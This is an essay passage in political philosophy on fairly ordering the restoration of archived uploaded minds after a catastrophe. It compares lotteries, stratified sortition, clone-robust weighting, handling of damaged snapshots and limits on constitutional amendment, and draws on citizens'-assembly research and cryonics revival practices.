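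In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius introduces the problem with a real case of rival electorates, Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the British government represented people in Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have considered those boundaries a kind of gerrymandering. Both could sincerely believe in settling the matter by referendum, but holding another referendum to decide who should vote would have raised the same question.

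Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think this regress is harmless, because a decision can be democratic even if nobody voted on who should make it. They imagine a monarch who sets fair rules for debate and voting just before giving up power. The people's later decisions under those rules would still be democratic. Similarly, a restored society could hold genuine elections even if its membership rule came from an old backup contract. But this defence would work for many different rules, including some that favour B.

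Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson suggest choosing among them by asking what makes democracy worth having, and accept that people will answer differently. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whose interests a decision might affect. Archived minds have more at stake in a restoration than anyone else, so this favours the archive over the survivors. It would exclude the 250 A minds without snapshots, since no decision can affect them now. Someone who values democracy because it gives people equal power might prefer the population just before the attack, so that A minds do not lose influence because they were poor.

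Arrhenius separates democracy as an ideal from the practical methods people use to approach it. A method can be useful without fully realising the ideal, and people can compare methods by how close they come. The rules for restoration below are methods in this sense, and each has a weakness that a determined faction could exploit.

### Drawing lots

The simplest rule is a lottery that gives every stored mind the same chance. In the original archive, where all 600 A minds and 400 B minds have snapshots, a random first wave of 100 would contain 40 B minds on average. B would get a majority only about 1% of the time. About 8% of the time, A would get at least two thirds of the places, which might be enough to amend a constitution that it could not amend with its usual 60%. Luck matters less in larger waves. If 50,000 of a million minds can run, B's share will be within half a percentage point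 of 40% about 98% of the time.

*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that the fairness of an allocation depends on people's chances before the draw. On this view, the 900 minds left in storage would have no complaint, because each had the same 10% chance as the winners. On the rival view, fairness depends on the result, so having had a chance does little to make up for never being restored. But holding a lottery also shows respect for the losers' claims, which picking favourites would not.

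Giving every mind an equal chance of restoration may be wrong if some have stronger claims than others. Bostrom and Shulman point out that beings with equal moral status can deserve different treatment, as when doctors give life-saving care to a younger patient who will benefit more from it. A restorer could give extra lottery tickets to minds whose snapshots were about to decay. But each reason for extra tickets would give the restorer another way to help one side.

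A dishonest restorer who wanted a B majority could also draw the first wave in private and redraw until they got one, which would take about 80 attempts on average. The restorer should therefore draw only once, in public, and use that draw to set the restoration order for the entire archive. If the draw covered only the first wave, the majority in that wave might vote to restore only its own side, as in the earlier example of 51 B minds and 49 A minds.

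### Keeping groups in proportion

A stratified lottery draws separately from each group, so that luck cannot change the balance between them. From the original archive, the restorer would draw 60 of the 600 A minds and 40 of the 400 B minds, and every mind would still have a 10% chance. In the society where backups are expensive, restoring 60 A minds and 40 B minds in the first wave requires unequal chances, 17% for each of the 350 stored A minds and 10% for each of the 400 B minds.

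Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a question of policy, have the same conflict between balance and equal chances. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but usually only 2% to 5% agree to take part. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often, so organisers set quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that meet the quotas while keeping the volunteers' chances as equal as possible.

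Older programs picked people one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to make a quota impossible to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of selection. The new algorithms calculate how likely each whole panel should be, then draw one.

A small example shows the difference. Six minds compete for two places, and the quotas require exactly one northerner and exactly one engineer. The six are:

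- one northern engineer
- two northerners who are not engineers
- two southern engineers
- one southerner who is not an engineer

Five pairs meet the quotas. The northern engineer can be paired only with the southerner who is not an engineer, while either of the other northerners can be paired with either southern engineer. If all five pairs were equally likely, the northern engineer and the southerner who is not an engineer would each have a 20% chance of being chosen, and the other four minds would each have a 40% chance. Giving the first pair a probability of one third, and each of the other four pairs one sixth, gives every mind a one-third chance.

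Real assemblies have too many valid panels to list. The algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for those, and searches for the panel that would improve fairness most. It adds that panel, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until no other panel would help. This works because a small set of panels is always enough. In the example, three pairs that share no members, each with a probability of one third, give people the same equal chances as all five pairs.

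Flanigan and colleagues' main version, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. They tested it on data from ten assemblies, in nine of which LEGACY, a widely used older program, gave some volunteers almost no chance. In an assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, where the average chance was 6.4%, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%.

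Organisers in Michigan turned LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to pick three digits in public. Every volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. A restorer who chose minds by the same kind of public draw would find it hard to discard an unwelcome result.

### When the recovery needs engineers

A lottery can leave out someone essential. If only five of the 1,000 minds know how to repair the main power station, a random wave of 100 has a 59% chance of including none of them. The restorer could restore those five first and draw the other 95 at random, perhaps with quotas to keep the whole wave balanced.

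A restorer who needs many engineers would not usually have to accept a B majority. In the earlier example, 150 of the A minds and 200 of the B minds were engineers. If half of the first hundred must be engineers, the restorer can run 30 engineers and 30 others from A, and 20 engineers and 20 others from B, which keeps the wave at 60 to 40. Each A engineer would then have a 20% chance of being in the wave, compared with under 7% for the other A minds and 10% for every B mind. The wave could even consist entirely of engineers, 60 from A and 40 from B.

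Balance is impossible if the recovery needs all 350 engineers at once and the machines have no room for anyone else. A restorer who claims this should have to show that fewer engineers would not be enough. The restorer could also define the necessary skills to favor one side, so publishing a list of essential jobs before anyone looks up who can do them would be safer.

### Disputes over labels

Quotas depend on sorting minds into groups, and people will disagree about the groups. A mind that favoured A for fifty years and B in its last two snapshots could belong to either. Ten yes-or-no questions create 1,024 possible groups, more than the number of minds in the archive, so no restorer could match every combination of opinions. A plain lottery will usually come close to the archive's split of opinion on each separate question, including questions that nobody thought to ask.

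Groups can also split or merge to gain places. If the rule gave every recognised movement the same number of places, the B minds could register as two movements and take two thirds of them. Quotas in proportion to size would remove this incentive, but they would give minds a reason to register under a false label wherever it improved their chances. In the society with expensive backups, a B mind that expected a catastrophe could register as an A supporter and raise its chance of restoration from 10% to 17%.

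LEXIMIN is especially easy to exploit in this way. Baharav and Flanigan explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) that a volunteer can sometimes guarantee selection by misreporting their traits. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) considers groups who lie together to improve a member's chances, reduce somebody else's, or gain places for a faction. It reports that under LEXIMIN, such a group can raise a member's chance by almost 100 percentage points as the number of volunteers grows. Under certain assumptions, an alternative that makes the draw as random as possible resists manipulation as well as any rule can.

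This protection can make chances less equal. In the six-mind example, the most random draw gives all five pairs the same probability, so each mind's chance is again either 20% or 40%.

A mind in storage cannot lie about itself, but whoever keeps the records can relabel it. The restorer could reduce this risk by using only labels that several independent records from before the catastrophe agree on. Records of opinions would often fail that test, which leaves traits such as age, occupation and home region. The Facebook vaccination survey described earlier showed that a sample matched on a few such traits can still be badly biased.

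### Copies stored in advance

A lottery that gives a ticket to every saved mind rewards anyone who saves extra copies. Suppose an archive holds 600 supporters of A and 400 supporters of B. If one B supporter added 1,000 copies of itself, B would have 1,400 of the 2,000 tickets. If one instance of each lineage were run before any second copy, the split would return to 600 against 400, however many copies the archive held.

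Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, because they can be more alike than one person is at two distant ages. This gives some support for treating copies as a unit, but less as the copies diverge. Second copies would also keep their place in the queue, though that doesn't help them much if the hardware never has room for them.

A faction could get round the rule by altering its copies slightly and registering each as a new lineage. Comparing the minds themselves would then be safer than relying on the register. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) describes a way to stop near-duplicates from gaining extra weight, which a restorer could use to set chances in a lottery. (Weighting copies' votes after a restoration is a separate matter, discussed earlier.)

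The method places items at positions that reflect their traits and gives each one a territory around it. Where territories overlap, the items share that part equally. If a trait is scored from 0 to 10 and territories extend one point on either side, a mind at 2 and a mind at 8 each get half the total weight. If the first mind makes a thousand exact copies, all the minds at 2 share the same half. If it makes one near-copy at 3 instead, their territories partly overlap, so they get 30% each and the mind at 8 gets 40%. Minds at least two points apart count as fully separate.

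A faction could therefore gain weight by making its copies different in ways that don't affect their politics. If musical taste were one of the measured traits, a thousand B minds could each adopt a different taste in music and still vote together.

Copying a mind can also reduce the weight of a different mind that resembles it. In the example with minds at 2, 3 and 8, a thousand exact copies of the mind at 3 would reduce the weight of the mind at 2 from 30% to about 20%, without affecting the mind at 8. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) analyses how much weight each item shares with each of its neighbours, and how adding clones dilutes those shares.

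Research on elections gives another reason to worry about near-copies. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and under three well-known voting rules, adding a clone of one candidate neither helps nor harms the others. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more candidates, none of the three rules keeps this guarantee when the clones are only approximate. In practice the failure was less serious. In data that included Scottish local elections and figure-skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one of them changed the result. These results concern candidates, so they apply to restored minds only by analogy.

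### Damaged and outdated snapshots

Restoring everyone from their latest undamaged snapshot would stop the restorer from choosing a convenient date for each mind, but it would still treat people unequally if some saved more often than others. Suppose a scandal turned many minds against B four months before the attack. Everyone who saved monthly would remember it, but about two thirds of those who saved yearly would not.

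The restorer could instead choose a cut-off a year before the attack and restore each mind from its last snapshot before that date. This would keep the scandal out of everybody's memory, but the monthly savers would lose a year of their lives. People could also dispute the cut-off on the same grounds as the historical baseline dates described earlier.

An attacker could use the latest-snapshot rule to backdate minds. If 101 A minds once favoured B, the attacker could damage all their later snapshots and nothing else in the archive. An honest restorer following the rule would then give B a majority of 501 to 499. The pattern of damage would reveal the tampering, because the chance of 101 random failures all affecting A minds is less than one in a billion billion. The restorer could hold those minds back until technicians had tried to repair the newer files, though that would help B in the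 meantime.

Even accidental damage can upset the balance. If half of the B minds had no usable snapshot, an ordinary lottery would draw from 600 A minds and 200 B minds, and B's expected share would fall to 25%. A stratified lottery could keep B at 40% by doubling the chances of the remaining B minds. Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem when members drop out, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose their replacements. A restorer could draw reserves from each group in advance, so that nobody could choose a replacement after seeing which minds could not be restored.

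The restorer also needs a test of damage that does not depend on what a mind believes. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* describes a type of lottery that uses a threshold to decide who has a claim, then draws among those who pass. An automatic check that a file is complete could serve as the threshold here, and it would leave far less room for political bias than a psychologist's judgement that a mind seemed "unstable".

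### The order in which cryonics organisations expect to revive people

Cryonics organisations, which store people at very low temperatures after legal death, have published some predictions about who will be revived first. Cryonics Archive's *FAQ* predicts that people with less damage, and those preserved by better methods, will probably return first. Best, in *Cryonics − Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, describes cryonics as generally "LIFO (Last-In, First-Out)", because the last people stored will have had the best technology and will probably have living friends or relatives who want them back. They can then revive people they knew who were stored earlier, and so on into the past. Some cryonicists have formally agreed to help revive one another.

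These are forecasts of what is technically and socially likely, and they would make poor rules of fairness. Reviving friends first would leave people without friends until last. If friends tended to share opinions, each wave would also tend to agree with the one before. Best expects a society capable of revival to be rich enough not to have to ration places as if on a lifeboat. That might be true of cryonics, but a society that had just lost most of its hardware would have to ration places.

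Alcor's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes terms that come closer to a rule. Alcor is an American cryonics organisation, and its patient care trusts must pay for revival once it becomes feasible, as long as this does not endanger the patients still in storage. The intended pace would let the trusts' earnings eventually pay for everyone's revival. A restorer could adopt both principles, for example by forbidding the first minds restored to make extra copies with hardware or power that the archive needed. These principles would protect the minds restored last, but would not determine the order of restoration.

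Even a fair order of revival would apply only to people who had paid for storage. Alcor, a cryonics provider, lists minimum prices of $200,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head alone. Most members pay through life insurance, which makes this more affordable, but Alcor still describes its typical members as highly educated. Reviving every Alcor patient would be neutral among those patients, but they would not be representative of the society they came from.

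### When may the new population change the constitution?

A first wave that is free to rewrite the constitution could undo any of these rules. The restorer could forbid constitutional changes until a set share of the archive is running. To find the right share, let p be a faction's share of the archive and q the share of votes needed for an amendment. If the faction restores all its own members first, it can keep control over amendments until the share of the archive that is running reaches about

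p/q.

B has 40% of the original archive, and its minds could all be restored first. If a simple majority can amend the constitution, the ban on amendments has to last until 80% of the minds are running, when B's minds are only half of them. If amendments need two thirds of the votes, the ban can end once slightly more than 60% are running. But if A's minds were restored first, A could abuse the same rule. With 60% of the archive, it would have a two-thirds majority until more than 90% of the minds were running, so a ban that protects both sides has to last at least that long.

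A high threshold gives power to anyone who can slow the restoration down. If the old constitution stayed in force until 90% of the snapshots were restored, a faction that liked it could stop at 89% and keep it indefinitely. If 15% of the snapshots were beyond repair, the society could never reach 90%. Counting only usable snapshots would solve that problem, but a restorer could then reach the threshold early by declaring opponents' files damaged. A fixed deadline would prevent endless delay, but a faction that was ahead would have a reason to delay restoring its opponents until the deadline passed.

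The first wave could also do lasting harm without changing the constitution, for example by selling the power stations or appointing judges for life. A stricter rule would make all the first wave's laws and appointments expire at the threshold unless the larger electorate renewed them. Sales would be harder to reverse, particularly if the buyers had already used the power stations to run more copies of themselves.
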